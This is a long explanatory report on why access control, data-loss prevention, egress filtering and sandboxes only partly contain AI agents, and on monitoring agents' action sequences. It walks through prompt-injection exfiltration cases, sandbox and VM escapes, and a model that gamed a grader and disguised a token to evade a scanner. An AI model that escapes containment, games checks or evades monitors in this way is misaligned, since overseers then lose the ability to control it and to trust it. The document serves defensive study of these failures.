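# Limits of access control, data-loss prevention and network segmentation for containing capable AI agents

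## What infrastructure controls check and what they cannot see

Infrastructure controls determine which files a user or program may open, which machines it may contact and how much data it may send out. Organisations built them to restrict employees, intruders and untrusted software, and now apply them to AI agents too. An agent here is an AI model that pursues a task by using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a company's own software. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, published by the US standards institute NIST, catalogues such controls. In August 2025 NIST proposed versions adapted to AI, including versions for single agents and groups of agents.

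Infrastructure controls can be applied to AI agents because the model in an agent does not act directly. Everything it does to the outside world passes through ordinary software, where controls can check it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. A program called the runtime sends the model the user's request, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns text. If the text contains a request to use a tool, the runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is done or the agent reaches its step limit.

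Pirch and colleagues compare the model to the user of an operating system, whose requests the system does not automatically trust, and the runtime to the kernel, the core program that grants or refuses those requests. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), calls the model an "untrusted code generator". By contrast, rules written in the agent's instructions work only through the model that reads them, as Pirch and colleagues point out, so text that arrives later can override them.

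### One task, followed through the checks

Suppose a sales manager at a wholesaler asks an agent to read a customer's file, install a charting package, and email the customer a report on the year's orders.

The agent's code runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment such as a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes the virtual machine used for its desktop agent, Claude Cowork. The machine has its own file system, and the only parts of the user's computer visible from inside it are a settings folder and a folder the user chooses to share. The shared folder can be read-only, readable and writable, or readable and writable with deletion blocked. The sandbox therefore allows or blocks each operation based on the file's location and the type of operation. It does not check whether the content is correct, so an agent with write access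 can enter wrong figures in a spreadsheet or overwrite last year's figures with nonsense.

The customer's file sits on a company server, which enforces access by checking each request to read, write or run something against the requester's permissions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who admits a visitor only if something the visitor possesses matches something the guard knows. It calls for checking every access to every object, a principle it names complete mediation. In the wholesaler's case, the server receives the agent's account, the file name and the operation "read", finds that the sales account may read customer files, and grants access. A policy can also use other facts, and NIST lists job function, time of day, location and a document's classification among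 them. But an agent that opens the file to write the report and an agent that opens it to copy the contents for a competitor would present the same account, file and operation, possibly at the same hour.

The type of policy determines what the agent may do with the file afterwards. NIST explains that under discretionary access control, someone who has access to information may pass it to anyone else. Under mandatory access control, which is stricter, the system labels data and users and blocks transfers to users without the right label. But the policy applies only within the system, so other means have to protect information that has left it.

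The usual remedy for excessive access is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. For the wholesaler, it would mean giving access to one customer's file instead of the whole database, and only for that task. Least privilege is very useful, and many organisations fall short of it. NIST warns that the permissions attached to a job role can exceed what the work requires. But least privilege cannot remove permissions that the job itself requires. An agent that must email customer data to a customer needs permission to read customer data and permission to send email.

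Network segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only listed connections between them. The NIST catalogue's rule, which FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)* reproduces for the US government's cloud-security programme, is to deny traffic by default and allow it by exception. For example, the sandbox's zone may be allowed to contact the company's internal store of software packages but not the payroll zone. When the sandbox requests the package, the device between the zones compares the source, destination and type of connection with its list and lets the download through. It has no information on whether the report needed that package or what the package does once it runs.

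A package store of this sort is a shared service, which several isolated environments may contact. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimize shared mechanisms because each one is a potential information path between its users. The July 2026 incident involving the AI companies OpenAI and Hugging Face, discussed below, tested segmentation. Anything fetched from outside brings text as well as code. Anthropic distinguishes the risk that the code is hostile from the risk that the text contains instructions the model then follows, known as prompt injection. Checking versions and signatures addresses hostile code but not planted instructions.

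The report then goes out by email and must pass an egress control, which limits the outside destinations a system may contact or how much it may send. Such controls commonly use an allow-list, a list of permitted destinations or actions, and refuse everything else. The control lets this message through because the customer's mail server is on the list and the report is small.

A flaw in Claude Cowork, reported to Anthropic by an outside party, showed how little a destination check can establish about a transfer. The product must contact Anthropic's own servers to work, so the allow-list permitted them. Instructions hidden in a file led the agent to upload other files from the user's folder to an attacker's account on those servers. The egress control allowed the uploads because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now regards each allow-list entry as granting access to every function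 reachable at that address. The company fixed the flaw with a filter that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential. The filter verifies identity but still does not check why the agent is uploading a file.

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software, the last check before the message leaves, looks for sensitive data on its way out of an organisation. The security vendor Trinity Cyber describes three parts: an inspection engine that searches for patterns such as card numbers and for the fingerprints of known documents, a policy engine that defines what counts as a violation, and an enforcement mechanism that blocks, quarantines, encrypts or raises an alert. If the report contains the customer's account number, the software may stop it, or a rule may let account numbers go to the customer they belong to. The software does not check what the manager intended or whether this customer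 was supposed to receive these figures.

### What "content-agnostic" means, and why DLP is a borderline case

All five of these are content-agnostic controls. The term covers any control that decides by identity, permission, destination, volume or fixed pattern, and does not judge what an action means or is for. One can write the decision as a function,

*d = f(i, p, t, v, m)*

where *i* is the identity behind the request, *p* the permissions on record, *t* the target or destination, *v* the volume and *m* the result of matching the content against fixed patterns. A given control may use only one or two of these. If two actions agree on all the values that a control uses, the control treats them alike, whatever the actions are for. Such a control can stop a harmful action only where the harm shows up in one of those values.

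Saltzer and Schroeder describe the oldest and purest example, a hardware register that holds two numbers, a base and a bound. A program may use memory addresses from the base up to the limit that the bound sets, and the hardware refuses all others. The hardware only compares numbers and doesn't consider what the program stores at an address or why the program uses it, so the check is fast and leaves little room for dispute.

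A person considers what an account is for once, when granting it access. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* reproduces a requirement that organisations consider "intended system usage" when they authorise access to a system. After that, the machine compares requests with the permission and cannot use the reasoning behind it. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed ways for a system to delay an action so that a person could judge it at the moment of use. For instance, a system could hold a change to someone's permissions for a day, or until a second person attempted the same change.

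DLP fits awkwardly in this class because it reads content, filling in *m* in the notation above, so it is not literally "agnostic". It is included because it flags the same matches whatever the sender is trying to do. The content filters NIST describes work mechanically, checking for specific words, listed values, ranges of values and hidden content. NIST adds in the same passage that some unstructured data, including free text, does not lend itself to rules about how sensitive its information is. A rule can describe the fixed form of an account number but not a plain-English sentence about the customer's money troubles, which may be the more damaging of the two.

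DLP vendors and users also disagree about what it is for. Trellix's *What Is DLP and How Does It Work?* cites a definition from the research firm Gartner that combines content inspection with contextual analysis and targets "inadvertent or accidental leaks". Trinity Cyber's definition includes malicious insiders and outside attackers. Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* gives the broadest definition, which covers any unauthorised use or transmission of sensitive data. For an agent, it is safer to assume the narrow definition, because software that catches a careless employee's mistake may not catch a sender who is trying to avoid it.

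DLP stops being content-agnostic when the software has a language model judge whether sending a message is appropriate, or holds the message for a human reviewer. This is action monitoring, in which a person or another model reviews what an agent does, and sometimes its written reasoning, and judges whether it is acceptable. NIST's catalogue, for example, includes human review for transfers where a fully automated decision is not possible. Products may well combine content-agnostic controls with action monitoring, and then it matters which of them produced the result.

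### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem*, by the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973), is the classic treatment of the risks that remain when access enforcement works perfectly. In it, a customer runs a program that belongs to someone else, called a service. The customer gives the service only the data it needs, and the system blocks every attempt to reach anything more. The service can still harm the customer in two ways: it may do its job badly, or it may leak the customer's data to its owner. Bad work produces wrong results as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to constrain a program so that it cannot leak.

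The phrase "borrowed program", often used for this problem, comes from Saltzer and Schroeder. They explained that companies could not simply avoid the danger, because a supplier's sorting program is useless without the data it is meant to sort, and requiring every program to be written in-house or thoroughly audited would be an "unbearable economic burden". Companies that give their files to an AI model they did not train are in much the same position.

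Lampson listed the leaks he could think of and sorted the routes into three categories.

- *Storage channels* use storage that the system maintains, which the service can write and an unconfined program can read, at once or later. A file left in the owner's directory is the plain case.
- *Legitimate channels* are routes that are meant to carry information and have permission to do so. Lampson's example is the bill. The owner must get a copy, and the service can encode data in it.
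- *Covert channels* carry information although nobody intended them to. A service can vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program on the same machine can observe the variation.

Each category calls for a different defence against agents. Access rules deal with much of the storage category, provided someone has identified all the storage, which Lampson thought was the main difficulty. Covert channels may be slow, but their capacity has to be measured, as discussed below. The email with the report is a legitimate channel, so blocking it would also prevent the agent from completing its task.

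Lampson began with the simplest rule that would work: a confined program must retain no information between calls and must not call any other program. He called the second condition total isolation and judged it "quite impractical". Programs constantly call the supervisor, now known as the operating system, to read files or obtain memory. Some of these calls happen without an explicit request from the program, when the machine moves data in and out of memory or divides its time between users. Total isolation would forbid all these calls, because even innocent-looking ones can leak information.

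Lampson's next rule allowed a confined program to call other programs as long as those were either trusted or confined too. This relied on a trustworthy supervisor to find and block every channel. Lampson argued that this could be done, though he admitted that a rigorous method of finding every channel was unlikely for a system of even moderate complexity. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything that the program puts into them. The customer works out the bill from published prices, and the supervisor slows the program down or adds meaningless disk activity so that the load on the machine reveals nothing. Where this is too inefficient, the customer can settle for a limit on how much leaks. Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder thought complete confinement in a shared system "very difficult, or perhaps impossible". They noted that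 a program could leak information by stopping, so that its user went back to its author for help and revealed that it had stopped.

Masking is hard to apply to agents. A customer can compute a bill in advance because it is short and follows a known formula, but nobody can compute an agent's report in advance without doing the agent's work. Fixed templates and length limits reduce the room for hidden content, but a useful agent must be free to choose some of what it writes. Lampson's requirement that a program have no memory has also become harder to meet. Although Anthropic's web product discards its sandbox's files after each session, the company reports that a growing share of an agent's context persists between sessions.

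Lampson's service had an owner waiting outside to collect the data, but an agent may not have one. A leak may start with a careless user, text planted by an attacker, or the model itself. Content-agnostic controls are appealing partly because they don't have to distinguish between these causes.

### Three things an operator may want to prevent

Confinement in Lampson's sense concerns preventing data from leaving. Operators of agents also face other risks, and a control that addresses one may be useless against another. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and denial of its use to people entitled to it. For agents, it also helps to sort violations by where they occur.

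*Data leaving* is the case of the uploaded files. Egress control and DLP address it most directly, and they work well when the data goes somewhere that ordinary work never requires, but badly when the work needs that destination. The log may not reveal the problem afterwards either. Anthropic writes that when planted text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log just shows "a successful, authorized API call" (an API is the interface through which programs use a service).

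*Damage inside the permitted area* means that the agent deletes, corrupts or falsifies things it is permitted to change. Anthropic says that a compromised Claude could still damage the folder the user has shared, and that the architecture is meant to keep it from reaching anything else. Least privilege makes the permitted area smaller, and a ban on deletion removes one sort of damage, but harmful and useful edits to what remains use the same permission. The area is also growing. In its 2026 account, Anthropic says it routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

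The sandbox and network segmentation are meant to stop an agent from *reaching systems outside the permitted area*. A sandbox escape occurs when an agent reaches something its sandbox was meant to keep from it, whether through a software flaw, a configuration error or a permitted route that nobody foresaw. Content-agnostic controls work best against this kind of action because the forbidden destination is enough to show that the action is wrong, and no one has to guess its purpose. However, the boundary must be sound, and the list that defines it must match what its author intended.

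Human insiders who misuse access their organisation gave them raise the same difficulty. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication is that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system.

People who accept this still disagree about how to contain an agent. Some, including Anthropic's engineers, who argue from their own products, put enforced boundaries first, because a boundary limits the damage whatever caused the failure. Others think operators must also judge what the agent does, because it can do harm using only permitted actions. The most pessimistic think no boundary will contain an agent that is both capable and useful, because the access that makes it useful also gives it ways to do harm.

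## The case for relying on enforced boundaries

People who put boundaries first start from the damage an agent could do. In May 2026, Anthropic's engineers split the risk of using an agent into the chance of a failure and the harm a failure could cause, which they call the "blast radius". They write that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance of failure, but the possible harm keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access. An operator can limit the harm by supervising what the agent does or by restricting what it can do. Anthropic does both, and advises others to design the restrictions first.

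Unlike a supervisor, an enforced boundary can stop a harmful action without recognising it as harmful, whether it started with a user, an attacker or the model itself. For example, if a password never enters the sandbox, nothing running there can send it out. Anthropic doubts that better models will remove the risk of harmful actions, because they make fewer obvious mistakes but are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. Its own models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

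Supervision also fails some of the time, because people tire of approval prompts and models that judge behaviour miss some unwanted actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an automatic mode in which a model decides whether a command may run. Anthropic reports that this model lets through about 17% of "overeager" actions and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Training the agent to resist attacks helps a great deal but does not stop every attack. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when they could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went.

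Small error rates add up over a long deployment. If a monitor misses each harmful action with probability *q*, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of *n* such actions is

*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

With *q* at 17%, the monitor has about an 84% chance of missing at least one of ten harmful actions. This figure crudely assumes that misses are independent. In practice, they cluster around the kinds of action the monitor fails to recognise, and an operator may shut the agent down after the first alarm. A sound boundary blocks every attempt, however many the agent makes. But if the boundary has a hole, whoever finds it can use it every time.

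### The phishing exercise of February 2026

Anthropic's best example is an attack it staged on itself. A researcher emailed an employee asking them to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code, and the employee ran it. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions but included a step for Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

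Anthropic's model-level defences rely on what the user wants and look for instructions from other sources, such as a web page or a file. Here the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that there was nothing anomalous for a classifier to detect, and that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. It says the effective defences would have been an egress control that blocked transfers to the outside address whatever the reason, and a file boundary that kept the credentials out of Claude's reach.

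The 24 runs show only how reliably one prompt worked, so they cannot be used to estimate how often phishing succeeds in general. The claim that only the environment could have stopped the attack also slightly overstates what the exercise showed. A monitor that checked the agent's actions might have flagged credentials going to an unfamiliar server, no matter who had asked for the transfer. This was also an easy case for the environment, because ordinary programming work does not involve sending cloud credentials to a stranger. In the Cowork leak, the data went through Anthropic's own servers, which the product needed to reach, so the egress control let it through.

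### What NVIDIA's and IBM's testers found

Testers at other companies reached a similar view by attacking agents. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published by the company's AI Red Team in July 2026, draws on six months of tests of agents ranging from simple coding tools to always-on digital assistants. The same weaknesses recurred in the agents that could be exploited. Unauthorized people could reach the agent, its tools could run arbitrary code, its outbound connections were unrestricted, or it could read passwords and keys in plain text.

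The most common defence the testers met was an instruction telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model as judge. They routinely got past both by making harmful requests look legitimate. NVIDIA says recent models are harder to manipulate but that testers with enough time and skill can still subvert nearly all of them. Controls outside the model hindered the testers more. Agents that answered only authorised users were much harder to test, and egress controls forced the testers to work entirely through conversation with the agent, which was slower and less reliable.

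Even then, they sometimes got the secrets. The egress control blocked a direct transfer over the network, but the agent could still read the credentials and repeated them in the chat, a legitimate channel. NVIDIA recommends keeping long-lived secrets out of the agent's environment and issuing short-lived credentials that cover one task. The findings are persuasive as practitioners' experience, but NVIDIA publishes no success rates for comparison, and it makes one of the sandboxes it recommends.

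NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from January 2026, explains that an application can inspect a command before it starts but loses control once that command launches another program. The operating system can restrict every program in the sandbox, however it started. The guidance treats three restrictions as mandatory: no connections to arbitrary sites, no writing outside the agent's working folder, and no changes to the agent's own configuration files, which other software may later run outside the sandbox. It also recommends a virtual machine over an ordinary container, because a container shares the host's kernel and a flaw in that kernel can expose the whole computer.

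*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM, 2026) describes 2025 tests of two systems without these restrictions, an assistant that fixes software bugs and a platform for building chatbots. In both, the testers could run their own commands on the hosting system. The containers had too many privileges and could open outside connections, and the bug-fixing assistant's container could also reach stored copies of other customers' code.

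The assistant's developers had relied on user approval and a list of permitted commands. Approval failed because an issue report could contain instructions that the agent read but the reviewer did not see. The list failed because the software matched commands as text, and some permitted commands could do more than the developers realised. The case supports NVIDIA's point that a rule should apply where an action takes effect, not to a description of the action. It does not simply show that rules beat judgement, because the list was a content-agnostic control too. Eykholt and colleagues recommend sandboxing and detailed access control, but also input and output filters and better logs of what agents do.

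### Three ways to isolate Claude

Anthropic uses a different boundary in each of its three main agent products, depending on what the agent needs and how well its users can judge what it is doing.

On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, code runs on the company's servers in a temporary container. The container uses gVisor, software that sits between the code and the server's kernel. The agent cannot reach the user's computer, so the danger is mainly to Anthropic's infrastructure and other customers. The drawback is that the agent has no access to the user's files and no lasting workspace.

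Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine and needs the files and tools there. It originally asked permission before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic then added a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, which lets the agent read files but limits writing to its workspace and denies network access by default. A more privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, so a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can let a command run unsandboxed when it shouldn't.

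Claude Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to be able to judge shell commands, so its boundary is a virtual machine that is always on. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, isolates it from the host computer. The user's credentials stay on the host, and the virtual machine gets a limited token that Anthropic can revoke separately. In the original design, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside it had the authority to grant an exception.

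Anthropic later moved part of the agent out of the virtual machine, because the product was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, shell commands and the code Claude writes still run in the virtual machine. The software that manages the conversation, the tools that read and write files in connected folders, web fetches and local plug-ins now run directly on the user's device, where the application checks permissions. Anthropic says the change had minimal security impact. However, Cowork now relies on application-level checks for more of what the agent does, and NVIDIA's January guidance warns that tools running outside a sandbox can make the sandbox easier to bypass.

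### If the agent takes over its virtual machine

A capable agent might gain root access, or full administrative control of the operating system inside its virtual machine (the "guest"). Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine. Two operate outside the guest's kernel and would survive such a takeover. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic deliberately kept minimal because it relies mostly on the outer layers. In its comparison of the three products, Anthropic lists the hypervisor and vsock, a communication link between a virtual machine and its host, as protecting the user's workspace.

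According to the Anthropic overview, the virtual machine itself enforces egress filtering, system call restrictions, and separation between different users' sessions. An agent with root access could presumably tamper with these controls. The hypervisor would still be intact after such a takeover, and credentials that never entered the guest would still be safe, but the limits on outside connections might fail. This weakens the argument from the phishing exercise, which depends on egress control. Docker's sandboxes avoid the problem by routing all outbound TCP traffic through a proxy on the host. They give the agent administrative rights inside the virtual machine by design and rely on the hypervisor as the boundary.

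The outer layer also depends on what the host shares with the guest. In July 2026 the security company Accomplish AI showed that an agent in a local Cowork session could gain root and then read and write files across a Mac, including those holding credentials. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that the host had shared its file system with the guest through a connection that only root was supposed to use. Only a protection inside the guest kept the agent from the rest of the user's files, so an agent with root there could reach them without any flaw in the hypervisor. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix, and the next version ran in the cloud by default.

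### Airlock

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent has already taken over its machine. The design, from Imperial College London and Microsoft Azure Research, runs the agent in one virtual machine and the software that checks its requests in another. The processor's hardware protects each virtual machine's memory from the other and from the host.

The agent's machine has no disk or network connection that it can use on its own. The agent's requests to contact websites go to the checking machine, called the Airlock VM, which compares the destination and type of request with the user's policy. If the policy allows the request, the Airlock VM opens the connection itself and passes the data back and forth. File requests go through a similar check. The agent holds only fake credentials, which the Airlock VM replaces with real ones in requests to approved destinations.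 An optional ledger records file accesses and connections and sends these records to an append-only store elsewhere, so that nobody can quietly rewrite them later.

The threat model lets the attacker control the agent from the outset, along with its kernel and the host's operating system and hypervisor, and the host may collude with the agent. Abdollahi and colleagues trust the hardware, its firmware, the Airlock VM and the user's choice of policy. If the Airlock VM is compromised, enforcement ends, but records already in the outside store survive. The guarantees do not cover physical attacks, denial of service, wrong answers from the agent or misuse of permitted remote services. Some covert channels also remain, for example through timing or competition for shared hardware. Nor does the guarantee, in the paper's words, "establish the intent of policy-permitted actions".

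To measure the overhead, the team ran 12 tasks six times in each configuration, using the open-source agent OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The comparison system ran the same sandbox software inside a single virtual machine, so the figures measure the overhead of adding the second machine, not the overhead of sandboxing as a whole.

| Measure | Single virtual machine | Airlock | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
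| Average time per task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
| Average time per task, with the ledger | 85.7 s | 95.0 s | +11% |
| Local processing per task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |

Individual parts slowed down more when tested separately. The link that carries the agent's network traffic to the Airlock VM moved 51–70% less data per second than a link within one machine. File access was at most 14% slower, except when a program forced each small write to reach the disk before continuing, which cut throughput by 35% and raised the delay to 2.5 times the baseline. Waiting for the AI model took over 70% of each task's time, so users would notice only part of these slowdowns.

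Abdollahi and colleagues could not buy a processor with the Arm security features the design needs, so they approximated its performance on a small development board. They expect the overhead to be lower on real hardware. The task times are also noisy. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% faster with Airlock, in runs where the agent happened to take fewer steps. The team did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

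### Faults of construction

Supporters of enforced boundaries concede that they must be built correctly. Anthropic found that the standard parts of its products, such as hypervisors and gVisor, held up, while the parts it wrote itself failed. It wrote the filter that allowed the Cowork leak. It also wrote the code behind three vulnerabilities in Claude Code, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, in which the program processed settings from a downloaded project before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed each one by making the program wait for the user's decision.

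Outsiders have found more flaws of this kind. NIST's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, an entry in the US vulnerability database, records that Cowork did not verify the contents of its virtual machine's disk image before starting it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the security company Armadin found a chain of flaws around the Windows version of the virtual machine. Anthropic replied that the finding did not qualify, since the attacker would already need to be running code on the user's computer. The disk-image flaw has the same requirement, so these two cases are better evidence about the quality of custom parts than about whether an agent could break out.

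A good boundary can also be switched off or never switched on. Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, the documentation for its US government edition, says that programming sessions on Windows have no operating-system sandbox, and that on Linux commands can run outside the sandbox if a required package is missing. Users can also exempt particular commands: "The sandbox limits Claude, not a user who chooses to loosen it." Eykholt and colleagues found that OpenClaw's permission lists applied at so many overlapping levels that users could easily write a policy they did not intend. Buyers may struggle to check any of this. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, praised Anthropic's account partly because sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation.

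Still, supporters can argue that all these failures have ordinary engineering remedies, because someone left out a control, shared too much or trusted an input too early, and fixing these mistakes does not require software that can distinguish good intentions from bad ones. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, made this argument about the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. He told The Stack that the agents did not need a proxy to download software packages, because people or other agents outside could have placed the packages in a read-only location. He also asked why OpenAI had not used a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction.

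Almost any escape looks like a construction fault once someone has explained it, so this defence is hard to disprove. A fairer test would define a well-built boundary in advance and then see whether capable agents can get out. Some results of that kind already count against the claim that mature parts hold. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that agents the company used to attack its own defences escaped hardened virtual machines. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who found that an off-the-shelf virtual machine could not contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills: "There is simply too much attack surface."

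Airlock addresses this by giving the agent much less to attack. But its prototype adds or extends about 12,600 lines of code, much of it in the parts that have to be trusted, and none of that code has yet been through the years of attacks that made Anthropic's engineers confident in standard components.

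## The case for judging what the agent does as well as what it can reach

Even a correctly built boundary is designed to let permitted actions through. Advocates of action monitoring conclude that when every step is permitted, the only way to tell harmful activity from legitimate work is to judge what the agent is doing. OpenAI argued for this at length in 2026, though not as a replacement for boundaries. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists monitoring as one of three safeguards, alongside alignment (training the model to behave as intended) and security measures that limit what the model can reach.

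OpenAI came to this view partly through trouble with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes one case. While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and tried to retrieve them from the grading system. A scanner detected an authentication token, a kind of digital key, and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the token to get past the scanner, and stated this purpose both to the user and in its reasoning.

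The scanner matched a fixed pattern, as DLP software does, and the model changed the pattern while pursuing the same goal. Anyone who read the whole session would have seen the agent receive a refusal and then try to get around it. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. It wants operators to ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

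In the notation used above, a content-agnostic control decides from the facts of one request. A reviewer of whole sequences computes something closer to

*d = g(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ, T)*

where *a₁* to *aₖ* are the agent's actions so far and *T* is the task it was given. Two sessions can end in the same upload and differ in everything that came before, and only the second kind of check can treat them differently. Some content-agnostic controls also have a memory, such as a daily cap on outgoing data, but they just add up amounts.

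Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, makes a related argument from security tests in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached real systems outside the tests. An agent in such a test has permission to attack a simulated server, but the same attack on a real company's server is unauthorised. If the network connects the agent to both, nobody can tell from the connection which one it may attack. This is a weaker argument for judgement than the token case, because a correct list of authorised targets would separate the two servers without anyone judging the agent's purpose. Raftari proposes such a list, signed and machine-readable, with monitoring in case the list or the network is wrong.

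### What the reviewers examine

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of monitoring: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that acts as a reviewer, an investigative agent, and a further automated investigation. People respond after the last layer. The probes run on every token, or piece of text, that the model produces and pass possible problems to the later layers. Those layers check the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

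The staging saves money because the expensive reviewers examine only part of the traffic. Even so, OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored model, with large differences between workloads. But if the probes miss something, the better, later reviewers will presumably never see it.

Raftari gives less weight to the agent's reasoning, which may be incomplete or may not reflect why the agent acted, and recommends judging effects, such as where data moves, whether the agent gains new privileges and whether it sets up lasting access. OpenAI has so far found the reasoning revealing. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI says that agents trying to mislead the automated graders were "highly explicit" about it in their reasoning, and that none of the observed attempts changed the logs its monitors rely on. This doesn't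 establish that later models will be as open.

Raftari also sets out how a monitor could turn scattered signs into a decision. It tracks repeated failure at the task, probing of the boundary, unexpected outside contact, communication between separate runs, changes of privilege and gaps in the logs. From the signs up to time *t* it estimates

*Lₜ = P(the agent crosses the boundary within the next h steps | signs up to t)*

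If *Lₜ* reaches a stopping threshold, the system blocks the action and ends all related runs. If it reaches only a lower threshold, the system pauses the run for independent review. Operators must fix both thresholds before the run and test them for the harm caused by false stops as well as the risk of missed events. Most of these signs are plain facts that a content-agnostic system could record, so judgement is needed mainly to weigh them together. Nobody has yet tested the model. Raftari hypothesises that a monitor combining such signals would detect coordination between agents sooner than one that tracked only reasoning or only infrastructure.

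### When review happens, and who can stop the run

Claude Code's automatic mode, described above, judges a command before it runs, so a correct refusal prevents the harm. The monitor OpenAI built for its long-running model checks the session while it is running. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Reviewing logs afterwards is too late to stop data from leaving, but it can help an operator repair damage and learn from it.

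Monitoring an agent during a session is useful only if the agent can be stopped before it causes harm. Raftari proposes comparing the shortest time an agent needs to cause damage with the time needed to raise an alert and stop the agent. OpenAI's rules from August allow a rough comparison. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If the activity is likely to have violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause it unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule requires the teams to justify letting the activity continue, which matters when a halt is expensive and the evidence is ambiguous.

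If each step takes the full half hour, the agent keeps working for an hour. A response within an hour can interrupt an intrusion that takes days, as the one in July did, but it is far too slow for a case like Anthropic's phishing exercise, where the agent only needed to read some credentials and send them.

OpenAI has since automated some of the response. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's 18 November statement, work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order, but that doesn't include the time they take to decide. The stop mechanism also has to work. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted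 training environment in September and the kill switch failed.

### How well reviewers have done

The most definite figure is still Anthropic's for Claude Code's automatic mode, which catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they run. The calculation above uses the 17% it misses. The figure is the company's own and covers one product, and "overeager" suggests an agent that oversteps while trying to finish the user's task. It should not be read as a catch rate for an agent that is under an attacker's influence or hiding what it does.

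Still, 83% looks better when compared with relying on users to review each request. Before the automatic mode, users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate is consistent with users tiring of the prompts, but it is not a failure rate, because most of the requests were presumably harmless.

The figure also means different things for different kinds of harm. The calculation in the previous section assumed that one missed action was enough to do damage. If the damage instead requires three overeager steps in a row, and the monitor catches each with a probability of 83%, independently of the others, the chance that all three get through is

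*0.17³ ≈ 0.005*

or about half a percent. The assumption of independence is again generous. If every step resembles ordinary work, a monitor that judges them singly will tend to miss them all for the same reason, and this is the situation in which reviewing the sequence should help most.

OpenAI tested its review of sequences by putting the long-running model back in a small set of internal environments where it had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgment deserves some caution, because in two of the misses something other than the reviewer helped keep the outcome mild. In one, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried to enter some belonging to other employees, but failed. In the other, it issued a command that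 would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

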